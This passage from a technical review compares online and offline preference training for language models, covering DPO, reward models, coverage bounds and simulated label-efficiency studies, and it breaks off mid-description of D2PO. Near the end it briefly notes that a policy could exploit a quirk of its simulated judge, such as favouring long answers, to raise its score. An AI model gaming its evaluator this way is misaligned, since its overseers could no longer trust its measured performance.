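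With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO after the same number of gradient steps. When Swamy and colleagues trained both on smaller and smaller fractions of the human labels, keeping the number of labels equal between them, online DPO held a roughly constant lead of 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate.

A policy trained with offline DPO improved further after a round of online DPO, even though the reward model was trained on the same labels. A second pass over the stored pairs did not help as much. The policy had evidently not learned everything it could from those labels during offline training.

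Swamy and colleagues then tested whether proxy-labeled samples help by adding redundant data. Such data can make a problem easier to solve without adding information, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the answer. If this explains the benefit, more samples should help more. The researchers added prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data, nearly tripling the training set, but the win rate barely moved. This is good evidence against a benefit from quantity alone, but it doesn't test Tang and colleagues' explanation, because all the extra samples came from the same early policy.

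The gap could also arise because offline methods fail to keep the policy close to the starting model. Song and colleagues proved that such methods need better coverage for this reason, but the gap remained here even though both arms used the same regularizer.

The human-labeled summaries came from a mixture of models, so Swamy and colleagues also built a dataset in which the starting model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. Offline DPO on these pairs did about as well as online DPO from the starting model. The reward model and the 25 attempts brought no clear advantage once the stored pairs came from the policy about to be trained. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from the mix of models in the human-labeled dataset. A round of online DPO starting from the offline-trained policy still helped, and by then the policy had changed and its samples were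 new.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues argue that sampling helps because a model that judges responses well is simpler than one that writes them well. In their maze example, a model can judge a finished path just by checking whether the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it has to choose the right direction at every cell it might enter. Computer scientists call this difference a *generation-verification gap*.

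For language, this is the contrast from the previous section between scoring a finished response and choosing every token. For a policy to choose optimally (again with an entropy bonus), its score for the next token a, given the text s so far, must be

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} \exp\big(r(x,y)\big)$$

The sum runs over every possible way of finishing the response, so Q may be complicated even if r is simple. DPO trains next-token scores directly, so it has to learn Q from the labels. With a reward model, only r has to be learned from the labels, and reinforcement learning then uses computation rather than more labels to find the policy.

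If training tends to find simple reward models, and simple ones need fewer labels, then the second stage of the two-stage method only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues conclude in the version published at ICLR 2026 that the two-stage method should therefore need less data.

Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for an artificial task with two-token responses. Each token has d features, and only k of the first token's features affect the reward. With n labels, a reward model can reach an error of about k log(d)/n, while no estimator can bring DPO's error below about d/n once n is large. If d is 1,000 and k is 10, the second figure is about 14 times the first, ignoring constants.

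Achieving the small error requires an estimator that searches over subsets of features, which is impractical when there are many features. For a practical estimator, the guaranteed error bound is only about the square root of k log(d)/n, which is weaker than d/n at the sample sizes where DPO's limit applies (n of roughly d² or more). The theorem therefore shows that labels can support a much better reward model than a DPO policy, but not that ordinary training will produce it.

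Swamy and colleagues found some support for the claim that judging summaries is easy. When they had reward models of different sizes pick the best of several summaries, a model much smaller than the policy picked about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. They also predicted that online sampling would stop helping if judging and writing became equally hard, and tested this in two ways.

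Writing a two-word summary takes almost no planning, so it should be about as easy as judging one. GPT-4o wrote and labeled the training pairs for this task, and a round of online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point.

ROUGE-L is a reward based on word overlap. It measures how closely a summary's words, in order, match those of a reference summary written by a person. Judging summaries perfectly by this measure would require knowing the reference for every post, and anyone who knew the reference could copy it out. Online DPO brought no improvement with this reward, but another pass of offline DPO brought a small one, so the policy could still improve.

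Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. With two-word outputs, there are far fewer likely responses, so a stored dataset can cover them more easily. In the ROUGE-L test, the stored pairs were the best and worst of 25 samples from the starting model, so the offline arm already had on-policy data with gold labels. A learned reward model may also score overlap poorly when the text being compared against isn't in its input, and sampling can't help much if the scores are bad.

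### A judge that cannot write

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of this explanation. It compares an ordinary reward model with the implicit one inside a DPO policy, and finds that the implicit model usually ranks new response pairs less accurately. The paper proves that the implicit model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them, so a need to learn both doesn't explain its lower accuracy.

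An implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the policy's total probability of answering correctly rises by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the starting model had a one in 10¹⁵ chance of writing a correct answer, the trained policy could rank every pair correctly and still have only about a two in 10¹¹ chance of writing one.

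An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. These are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, and they are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained on labeled pairs told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but it could not produce a valid route, even for the networks it had trained on.

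Razin and colleagues trace the implicit model's weakness to its reliance on exact wording. An ordinary reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which is similar for two sentences that mean the same thing. The implicit model scores a response from the probabilities of its specific tokens, and training that raises the score of one wording can lower the score of a paraphrase. In one test, models learned to prefer a few phrases of agreement over phrases of disagreement. When the researchers reworded the phrases, ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing.

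The difference was smaller on realistic data. After training on UltraFeedback, ordinary reward models ranked 75.2% of new pairs from that dataset correctly, compared with 64.6% for implicit ones. On paraphrased or translated responses, the figures were 66.5% and 60.2%. But the implicit models did better on math and code, ranking 72.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 62.1% for the ordinary ones.

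These results weaken one step in Swamy and colleagues' argument. Swamy and colleagues found that ordinary reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on held-out pairs, and attributed this to the greater complexity of what a policy has to learn. Reliance on exact wording could produce the same difference. As Razin and colleagues say, these results don't refute Swamy and colleagues' account of why the final *policies* differ. A policy that ranks routes perfectly but can't write one is an extreme case of a generation-verification gap.

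If a policy learns mostly about the wordings it trains on, that would also explain why sampling helps. The most useful wordings to train on would be the ones the policy is about to use, and sampling supplies them. A reward model can give a new sentence a high score because it resembles a preferred one, and training on that sentence then teaches the policy something the stored pair didn't.

### What each explanation leaves out

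A generation-verification gap doesn't explain the shuffled replay result. A preference model had labeled every pair in that dataset, so the policy should have benefited from judging being easier than generating, regardless of the order of the pairs. With IPO and small policies, it benefited very little. The gap also makes it hard to explain the experiment on the starting model's own summaries. Summarizing and judging were each as difficult as before, yet the reward model gave no clear advantage until the policy had moved away from the starting model.

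The size of the lead is also not fully explained. Swamy and colleagues expect it to vanish with enough labels, since a complete set of comparisons would determine the right choice at every token, but it stayed at 10 to 12 points over the range they tested. They suggest that the reward model grows more complex as labels accumulate but stays simpler than the matching policy, which is possible but hard to check. Shi and colleagues predict a gap that would remain even with unlimited labels when the policy is too limited to represent the ideal one. In their constructed example, even online DPO with true preference labels on well-chosen samples failed to close that gap.

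Tang and colleagues' emphasis on sampling also fits poorly with the results on two-word summaries. GPT-4o had written the stored pairs, so the policy's own samples should have been a clear improvement, but they added almost nothing. The emphasis on sampling also doesn't explain where a better policy's knowledge comes from. The information has to come from the original labels, and something must extract more of it than offline training does.

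The two explanations work better together. The reward model gets more out of the labels, for whichever reason, and sampling applies the reward model's judgments to responses where they can change what the policy writes. If either part is missing, the gain should shrink. That fits the failures of the ROUGE-L test, where the reward model probably added little, and of the shuffled pairs under IPO, where the policy received good judgments at the wrong time. It fits the Best-of-2 results less well, since timing hardly mattered there.

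A fixed reward model can keep helping only while its judgments stay accurate. Tang and colleagues found that their small preference models became less accurate during the online runs as the policy's responses drifted from the pairs the models were trained on. They think this partly explains why win rates eventually declined. Restoring the models' accuracy requires new gold labels on the policy's current responses.

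## How many labels should fresh collection save in theory?

In theory, collecting fresh labels can reduce the number a developer needs by a factor of twenty or more, but only when the starting model seldom writes the responses a better policy would write. Fresh collection saves few labels if the model already writes such responses often, and sampling from the current model won't find them if it practically never writes them. Theorists express this through *coverage*, which measures how well the responses in a dataset represent those of a better policy.

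### A good answer that rarely turns up

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The starting model writes A once in 2,000 attempts, and people prefer A in 68% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty would write A about half the time. Call this the *target policy*, π*. A common coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the target policy's probability for a response and the starting model's:

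$$C = \max_{y} \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here C is 0.5/0.0005, or 1,000. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the starting model already matches the target.

If the developer buys 12,000 labels on pairs from the starting model, only about 12 pairs will contain both answers. The rest will contain the same answer twice. A has a 15% chance of winning no more than half of those 12 comparisons.

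Suppose a first round of training raises A's probability to 10%. Then 18% of the new policy's pairs contain both answers, so a new label is 180 times as likely to be informative. If A had started at 40%, almost half the pairs would have been useful from the start, and a second round could hardly have raised that share.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage to explain why offline training can do worse than online sampling with a fixed reward model when both use the same human labels.

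Coverage conditions limit the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where π is a policy and π_ref is the starting model. *Global coverage* limits it for every possible policy, and *local coverage* only for policies within a given KL divergence of the starting model. Real language models technically meet the global condition, because they give every response some probability, but the limit is too large to be useful. If the starting model gives each token of some 100-token response a probability of one half, a policy that always writes that response has a ratio of about 10³⁰.

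DPO needs the global condition because, as in the earlier three-response example, it can favor a response nobody labeled. Song and colleagues prove that this can happen even when DPO has learned almost exactly the right rewards. Suppose the starting model writes only y₁ and y₂, and DPO's implicit reward for each is 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, both probabilities are about 90% of their correct values. The missing 10% goes to y₃, which the starting model never writes, so the KL divergence becomes infinite. The DPO loss doesn't change, because both rewards are off by the same amount.

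Training against a reward model prevents this. The starting model pays no KL penalty, so a policy that maximizes the objective must gain at least as much reward as it pays in penalty. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, that gain is at most 2R′, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

Only policies within that distance matter, so local coverage is enough. Song and colleagues bound each method's shortfall from the best policy by its coverage coefficient times the root-mean-square error of the learned reward. The local coefficient is never larger than the global one.

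The local coefficient can still be enormous. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, which allows a policy to always give a response that the starting model writes once in 485 million attempts. Song and colleagues recognize the problem and assume that the local coefficient is reasonably small. Their theorem is a good reason to expect online sampling to be safer, but it doesn't predict how many labels a developer would save.

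If DPO's weakness is that it doesn't penalize drift on the policy's own responses, adding such a penalty should help. Song and colleagues do this in hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Each step applies the DPO loss to stored pairs, then samples responses from the current policy and penalizes its KL divergence on them. These samples need no labels or reward model scores.

On forum-post summaries, switching from DPO to HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered its KL divergence from 69 to 49. For Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback, the same switch raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 28.4% to 30.7%. HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than PPO's had in earlier work. Drift therefore seems to explain part of the online advantage, which fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that a gap remained when online and offline training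 used the same regularizer.

### How one batch improves the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyze fresh labeling itself. In their model, every response has a list of d numerical features, φ(x, y), and a policy adjusts the starting model through d weights, θ:

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)\big)$$

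The error ε is the distance between the learned weights and the target policy's weights, θ*. Kim and colleagues define coverage by comparing how much the features vary in samples from each policy. By this measure, C is about 500 in the two-response example, and the share of informative pairs is also about 500 times as large under the target policy as under the starting model.

When a policy scores responses by their features, labels on some responses can teach it about others. In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the starting model gives each a probability of one third. Suppose people compare only the first two and prefer the second. Training then moves weight from the first feature to the second. If each weight changes by 1, the third response, which nobody labeled, rises to 67%, while the first falls to 9% and the second to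 24%. A winning response can thus lose probability because the policy has correctly extrapolated to a better one, so the falling probabilities that Tang and colleagues observed need not always be a bad sign.

In Kim and colleagues' version of on-policy DPO, each round has the current policy write pairs, buys gold labels for them, and fits DPO to that round's pairs alone. Their proof follows the error from round to round:

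1. The first batch comes from the starting model, so coverage is poor. If the batch is large enough, the update still lands closer to the target than the starting model was.
2. Policies closer to the target cover it better, so the next batch contains more of the contrasts that the policy still has to learn.
3. The same number of labels now leaves a smaller error. That puts the next policy in a region with better coverage still.

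Leaving out constants and setting β to about 1/R, as Kim and colleagues do, the bound for one round becomes

$$r_{\text{next}}^2 \approx \frac{R^2\, C(r)}{n}$$

where r is the distance to the target before the round, C(r) is the worst coverage at that distance, n is the number of labels in the round, and R is the starting distance. Suppose that C(r) = e^r, which is how coverage grows in one of their worst cases, and that C is 1,000 at the start. Then R is 6.9. A budget of 12,000 labels, split into three rounds of 4,000, gives the following distances.

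| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 32 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 1.8 | 0.15 |

For a single batch of 12,000 labels, the same formula guarantees only that the distance is at most 2.0. Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for single batches. In this example, it means the worst-case distance is at least about 0.29, however the developer uses the labels.

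Batch size matters because the formula guarantees an improvement only if the first round is large enough. With rounds of 1,000 labels, it gives a distance of 6.9 after the first update, which is no better than at the start. Twelve such rounds would use the same number of labels with no guaranteed improvement.

### From 100,000 labels to a few thousand

Under Kim and colleagues' lower bound, a learner limited to the starting model's samples needs on the order of C/ε² labels in the worst case. The bound covers PPO with a fixed reward model as well as offline DPO, because the reward model's labels add no information about preferences. On-policy DPO needs about C · ln(1/ε) labels once each batch exceeds the coverage threshold. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 labels for the limited learner and about 2,300 for on-policy DPO, or about 43 times fewer.

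The second formula is simplified. The full bound, still without constants and some logarithmic factors, is the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε). The table compares the two for C = 1,000 and R = 6.9.

| Error ε | One batch from the starting model | On-policy DPO, short formula | On-policy DPO, full formula | Gain with full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 690 | 2,600 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 2,300 | 4,800 | 21 |
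| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 4,600 | 480,000 | 21 |

With the full formula, the gain levels off at C/R², which is about 21 here. Fresh labels remove most of the penalty for poor coverage, but it still takes labels to average out the noise in people's choices, and at high precision this accounts for most of the labels required. Kim and colleagues describe the difference between ln(1/ε) and 1/ε² as an exponential separation, but their corollary also contains an R²/ε² term that eventually limits it.

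In other analyses, too, the lasting difference is in coverage. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-stage scheme that samples first from the starting model and then from an improved policy. Under this scheme, coverage adds a term to the number of labels needed instead of multiplying it. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that sampling from the current best estimate alone is enough for fast learning. Its online and offline bounds depend on accuracy in nearly the same way.

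In these two papers, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/ε, which matches Kim and colleagues' 1/ε² rate because ε is defined differently. Here, ε is the shortfall in KL-regularized reward, which equals β times the KL divergence from the target policy. Kim and colleagues' ε is a distance, and they show that this divergence is at most the square of that distance.

The example is also strict, since by this conversion, with β = 0.1, a distance of 0.1 means a shortfall of at most 0.001 in regularized reward. In the table, a developer who would accept a distance of 0.5 gains very little from fresh labels. These distances also don't measure win rate, because a policy that always gives one of several equally good answers can win as often as the target policy while remaining far from it.

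The formulas are better evidence of how label needs grow than of how many labels are needed, because proofs of this kind usually overstate constants by a wide margin. For example, Kim and colleagues' guarantee for on-policy DPO includes a factor of 52e⁴, or about 2,800, and another that grows at least as fast as d². Taken literally, it would require hundreds of millions of labels per batch for C = 1,000 and ten features.

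Kim and colleagues also find a better way to divide the labels among batches when coverage improves fast enough. The early batches should be large because coverage is still poor, the middle ones can shrink, and the final one should be large again for precision.

### How far the assumptions hold for language models

The proof's weakest assumption is that the policy is linear with fixed features. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) uses the same kind of policy, notes that it can describe a language model in which only the last layer is trainable, and cites some evidence that ordinary fine-tuning behaves similarly. But full training also changes the features, and a formula that reweights whole responses may not carry over to a model that generates one token at a time. The proof also assumes that each update finds the exact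 minimum of the DPO loss, which is realistic for a linear policy but not for a neural network.

Assuming that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model is milder, since it allows for people disagreeing at random. Kim and colleagues also assume the true rewards stay within a limited range. Without that limit, almost every comparison could have a near-certain winner, and DPO would need more labels to learn how large the reward gaps are.

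An exact labeler is harder to find. Random disagreement does no harm beyond the noise already in the model, but a consistent bias does. If people reliably choose the longer response, on-policy DPO converges to a policy that produces longer responses, and does so faster than offline training would. The same applies when a reward model supplies the labels.

Nobody knows C for a real model and task, so a developer can't check whether a batch is large enough. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that ordinary next-token training implicitly improves coverage of good responses, and that coverage improves faster than the training loss. That makes a moderate C plausible for tasks well represented in the pretraining data, but less plausible for novel ones.

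Another assumption is that samples from the target policy vary in every feature direction. In practice, a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time produces pairs with little to compare, so it learns little from new labels on them.

Kim and colleagues' experiments support the direction of their theory but don't measure label savings. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize forum posts, with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the labeler. On-policy DPO received newly labeled samples in each of five rounds, while offline DPO made five passes over the first round's data. The on-policy model kept improving across rounds, but the offline one stopped improving after its first pass and then got slightly worse. Because the on-policy model had five times as many labels, testing the theory would require training the offline model on an equally large batch of labeled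 samples from the starting model.

Their chat experiment with Llama 3 8B has the same imbalance, with three on-policy rounds against three offline passes.

| Training | Length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

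Offline DPO beat one on-policy round, presumably because of the extra passes, and also beat the third round on TruthfulQA and a science benchmark.

The chat experiments also tested *reward distillation*, which trains the policy on the difference between two reward scores instead of on which response won. A score difference doesn't have the randomness of a choice, so in theory the error falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, until it reaches the reward model's error. This helps when the labeler is a model that outputs scores, but people normally only pick a winner.

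One such method, REBEL, peaked at 43.8% in its third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues had predicted a decline because REBEL measures each update from the previous policy, so it applies the same reward again every round. If the reward should double the odds of one response, five exact updates multiply them by 32. Kim and colleagues' corrected version subtracts from the reward what the policy has already learned, and it was still improving in the fifth round.

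### When the good answer never appears

Fresh sampling helps only after the policy has produced a response worth labeling. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) constructs a two-response problem in which the starting model almost never gives the better response. With up to ½ · exp(1/(8β)) labels, there is a fixed chance that every policy online DPO produces falls well short of the target. The same is true of offline and iterative DPO.

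The bound depends heavily on β. The formula gives about 134,000 labels at β = 0.01 but only 6 at β = 0.05. The bound matters when a developer wants the policy to move far from the starting model, toward responses the starting model hardly ever writes. Kim and colleagues' result is consistent with the bound because it also requires a first batch of at least about C labels.

Deliberate exploration, which steers the policy toward unusual responses, can remove this dependence on C from the label count, but Foster and colleagues prove that it can't remove it from the computation. In their framework, any algorithm must draw at least on the order of the smaller of C and exp(R_max/β) samples, where R_max is the largest possible reward. Drawing 1,000 samples to find one good answer costs less than labeling them all, but if C is 10¹², neither drawing nor labeling that many samples is feasible.

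Kim and colleagues instead propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution computed before training. They choose that distribution so that the labels give accurate predictions for every possible response, including unlikely ones. In the two-response example, it would offer A and B equally often, so the developer wouldn't have to wait for A to turn up. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels per round grows as dR²/ε² and doesn't depend on C.

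For language models, this sampler mostly shows what good data could do in theory. Computing it requires known features and a separate optimization over the possible responses to each prompt. Kim and colleagues leave open whether repeating this optimization for every prompt can be avoided. Someone would also have to write the responses the sampler selects, which may be ones that no available model produces.

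### Reusing labels the developer already has

A developer with an old dataset needn't choose between it and fresh labels. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, train on both, with an exploration term added to the DPO loss. (Despite the name, this is a different method from HyPO, whose online samples carry no labels.)

In the linear setting with d features, purely online training needs on the order of d²/ε² labels in the worst case, where ε is now the shortfall in regularized reward. Purely offline training has a lower bound of the same order. The hybrid method needs about d · d_hyb/ε² new labels, where d_hyb is the number of feature directions that the old data covers poorly. If there are 100 directions and the old data covers 80 of them well, the hybrid method needs about a fifth as many new labels as purely online training. The old data can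 help even if it contains none of the best responses, because people's choices between mediocre responses still show which features they like.

This comparison favors the hybrid method because it sets the hybrid result for a helpful dataset against worst-case results for the alternatives, and because it counts only new labels. Bose and colleagues counted both stored and new labels in a simulation with 500 possible responses and 100 reward weights. Starting from 500 stored labels, the hybrid method came closer to the best policy than purely online or offline methods with the same total number of labels. That is encouraging for developers with existing data, but the simulation did not involve a language model.

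Better offline algorithms may not narrow the gap with online collection by much. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) studies a simpler problem with a fixed list of options and finds that an existing offline algorithm already matches the statistical limits.

### When no available model can represent the target

The label counts so far assume that the policy can represent the target exactly. Under that assumption, offline training also reaches the target, given enough labels and some coverage. Shi and colleagues drop the assumption and ask which method performs best with unlimited labels. In their analysis, "RLHF" means training a reward model once on the starting model's samples and then optimizing the policy exactly against it, while online DPO receives true preference labels on new samples.

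| What the models can represent | Result with unlimited labels |
|---|---|
| True reward and target policy | RLHF and DPO both reach the target |
| True reward only | RLHF does at least as well as DPO or online DPO |
| Target policy only | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| Neither, with identical limits | RLHF and DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, with different limits | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

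The case with identical limits matters most for fresh labeling. When a model can't be right about every response, labeling the starting model's samples makes it accurate on what the starting model writes, while labeling current samples makes it accurate on what the policy writes now. More offline labels from the same source can't make up for this difference, so fresh labels do more here than reduce the number of labels needed.

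In the second row, online DPO can stay behind RLHF. Shi and colleagues also found that online DPO's objective departs further from the true one as rewards grow. In their experiments with a perfect reward model, RLHF gained a clear advantage as they raised the reward scale from 0.4 to 4. They didn't analyze RLHF that keeps updating its reward model with fresh labels, which could combine the advantages of both.

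## Do fresh labels beat labels collected in advance in simulated tests?

In simulated tests, fresh labels have usually produced better policies than the same number of labels collected in advance. The largest reported reduction in the number of labels needed is more than tenfold. However, the method that achieved it also chose which responses to label, generated far more samples and used a different update rule, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of fresh labels on their own. Comparisons with fewer of these differences still favor fresh labels, except when the label budget is very small or the labeler performs poorly.

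If researchers use a program instead of human raters, they can collect a full set of labels for each method they want to compare.

### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

Asghari and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Gemma 9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model from Google. They took 202,000 different prompts from an internal collection that covers writing, coding, math, science and other topics. They used 200,000 for training, with one label each, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The rater was their Gemini-based simulator.

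Performance was measured by the win rate against the starting model, which was the simulator's average probability of preferring the new policy's response. Both models always chose their most likely next token during this evaluation. To generate responses for labeling, the policy sampled from its five most likely tokens at each step, which made the two responses in a pair more varied and the choice between them more informative.

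The study compared four arms.

| Arm | Who writes the labeled responses | Which pair gets the label | How training proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | Once, after all labels are in |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Random | From scratch each period, on all labels so far |
| Online | Current policy, updated every 64 labels | Two of 16 responses, at random | Small updates after each batch |
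| Information-directed | Current policy, updated every 64 labels | The two of 16 responses whose comparison is most uncertain | As in the online arm |

The offline arm actually uses online sampling with a fixed reward model, so it is probably a stronger baseline than ordinary DPO would have been.

All four arms use a similar training signal. If the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of beating another, the update raises the first response's probability and lowers the second's, each with strength 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its past weights.

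In the two online arms, Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With a constant of 0.05, for example, the two strengths above would become +0.25 and −0.15. Without the nudge, the win rate collapsed partway through training. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate also avoided it, but both gave a lower win rate than the nudge. The nudge plausibly helps by making the policy slightly more likely to repeat whatever it samples. That would counteract contrastive training's tendency to shift probability toward responses nobody has examined.

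The information-directed arm also estimates how uncertain the reward model is. It attaches 100 small networks to the reward model, each the sum of a fixed random part and a trainable part. Training makes their predictions agree on comparisons like those already labeled, while the random parts make them differ elsewhere. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulator labels whichever of the 120 possible pairs has the most variation in the networks' predictions. In one example, where the prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

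The offline arm needed 200,000 labels to reach the win rate that the information-directed arm reached with fewer than 20,000, a more than tenfold gain in data efficiency.

### How much of the gain comes from fresh labels

Comparing the periodic and offline arms is the best test of fresh labels in this study. Both arms fit a reward model from the same initial weights and then train the starting model against it with the same update rule. At 200,000 labels, they differ mainly in which models wrote the labeled responses. The starting model wrote all of them in the offline arm, but in the periodic arm it wrote only those for the first 25,600 labels, and improved policies wrote those for the other 174,400.

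Asghari and colleagues report that all three alternatives, including the periodic arm, did much better than the offline arm. Fresh labels therefore helped even when the number of labels and the training method were nearly the same. The periodic arm used more computing power because it retrained everything about eight times. Its reward models processed about 917,000 labels, counting repeats, compared with 200,000 in the offline arm. But its final reward model and policy received the same amount of training as those in the offline arm, so the extra computation helped only by producing better responses to label.

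This comparison can't explain the tenfold gain, though. At 20,000 labels, the periodic arm was still in its first period and had done exactly what the offline arm does. The only gain that Asghari and colleagues put a number on is that of the information-directed arm, which differs from the offline arm in several ways besides fresh labels:

- It generates at least 32 responses per label, compared with four in the offline arm. (For each batch of 64 labels, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 128 prompts.)
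- Its policy trains partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, while the offline policy trains on random pairs.
- It uses the nudge.
- It chooses the pairs to label.

An offline arm could use the first three of these without any fresh labels. Asghari and colleagues developed each arm by trial and error, so they may have tried some of these three offline, but they report no such test. The online arm labels random pairs but otherwise works almost the same way as the information-directed arm, so comparing the two separates the effect of choosing pairs from the rest. The information-directed arm's reward model also has a larger final component, but that component didn't improve the other arms.

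Another difference is the length of training. As described, the offline policy takes one training step per batch of 64 labels, so a run with 20,000 labels takes about 312 steps and one with 200,000 takes 3,125. Some of the offline arm's improvement with more labels may come from the extra steps, which a developer could take without buying more labels.

The offline arm also had an advantage not included in its label count. Asghari and colleagues saved its policy every 160 steps and used the version with the highest win rate on the 1,000 tuning prompts. For the longest run, this selection takes about 20,000 extra simulator judgments, roughly as many as the information-directed arm needed to match the offline arm.

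Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly on fresh labels, without a reward model. The best version did somewhat better than the offline arm but much worse than the online arm. In this setting, fresh labels helped much more when a reward model could extend them to other responses.

### Projecting a thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues project that their method would need one million labels to match offline training on one billion. They base this on fitting the same formula to the win rates of both arms:

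$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the policy performs as well as the starting model, and b determines how fast the shortfall, 1 − w, shrinks. Each arm has its own a and b.

To find the gain, let m be the number of offline labels that match n labels in the information-directed arm. Setting the two shortfalls equal gives

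$$\left(\frac{m}{a_{\text{off}}}\right)^{-b_{\text{off}}} = \left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{dir}}}\right)^{-b_{\text{dir}}}$$

Solving for m and dividing by n gives the gain:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{m}{n} = K\,n^{\rho-1}, \qquad \rho = \frac{b_{\text{dir}}}{b_{\text{off}}}$$

K is a constant that combines the fitted values, so the gain is proportional to a power of n. If both curves had the same exponent, ρ would be 1 and the gain would be the same at every budget. If the gain rises from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at one million, it grows 100-fold while n grows 50-fold, so ρ − 1 = ln(100)/ln(50), or about 1.18, and ρ is about 2.2. Matching each tenfold increase in labels for the information-directed arm would then take a 150-fold increase offline.

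| Labels, information-directed | Implied gain | Offline labels needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 50,000 | 29 | 1.5 million |
| 200,000 | 150 | 30 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

Only the first row comes from a direct comparison, because the offline runs ended at 200,000 labels. The last row extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the study collected, so small errors in the fit could change the result greatly. Starting from the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, an exponent ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at one million labels, and a ratio of 2.6 would give more than 5,000. The fitted curves also imply that offline training is ahead below about 2,800 labels, where the two curves cross.

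The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100% as labels accumulate. An average of 99% would require a score gap of about 4.6 on a typical prompt, and a nine-billion-parameter model may never reach that against the model it started from. If the information-directed arm levels off first, the gain will stop growing. If the offline arm levels off at a lower win rate than the information-directed arm, no number of offline labels will close the difference, and the gain will become infinite. We can't tell from the experiment which will happen. Theory doesn't clearly support unlimited growth either. In the example based on Kim and colleagues' bound, the gain leveled off at about 21 once poor coverage was no longer the main obstacle.

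The measured tenfold gain is much more credible than the projection, but it also depends on the simulator, which both labels the training pairs and judges the finished policies. A policy that learned to exploit a quirk in the simulator, such as a preference for long answers, would score higher for it. The simulator also chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, which the reward model assumes, and it has one fixed set of preferences, whereas a group of human raters would have many. Asghari and colleagues argue that results are more likely to carry over to people if the simulator is much larger than the policy, because people's choices are also too complex for the policy to represent fully. That is a good reason to prefer a large simulator to a simple rule, but it doesn't address the problem that the same quirks can affect both the labels and the evaluation.

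Other researchers would find the result hard to reproduce exactly, partly because Asghari and colleagues don't give the size of the nudge and the prompts come from inside Google. They state that they didn't intend to give enough detail for an exact reproduction.

### Four ways to spend a few thousand labels

D2PO, the method that Singhal and colleagues tested at equal gold budgets, stands for discriminator-guided DPO, where the discriminator is normally a reward model that keeps learning. Both the policy and the reward model start with training on the same 1,600 labels. The method then works as follows:

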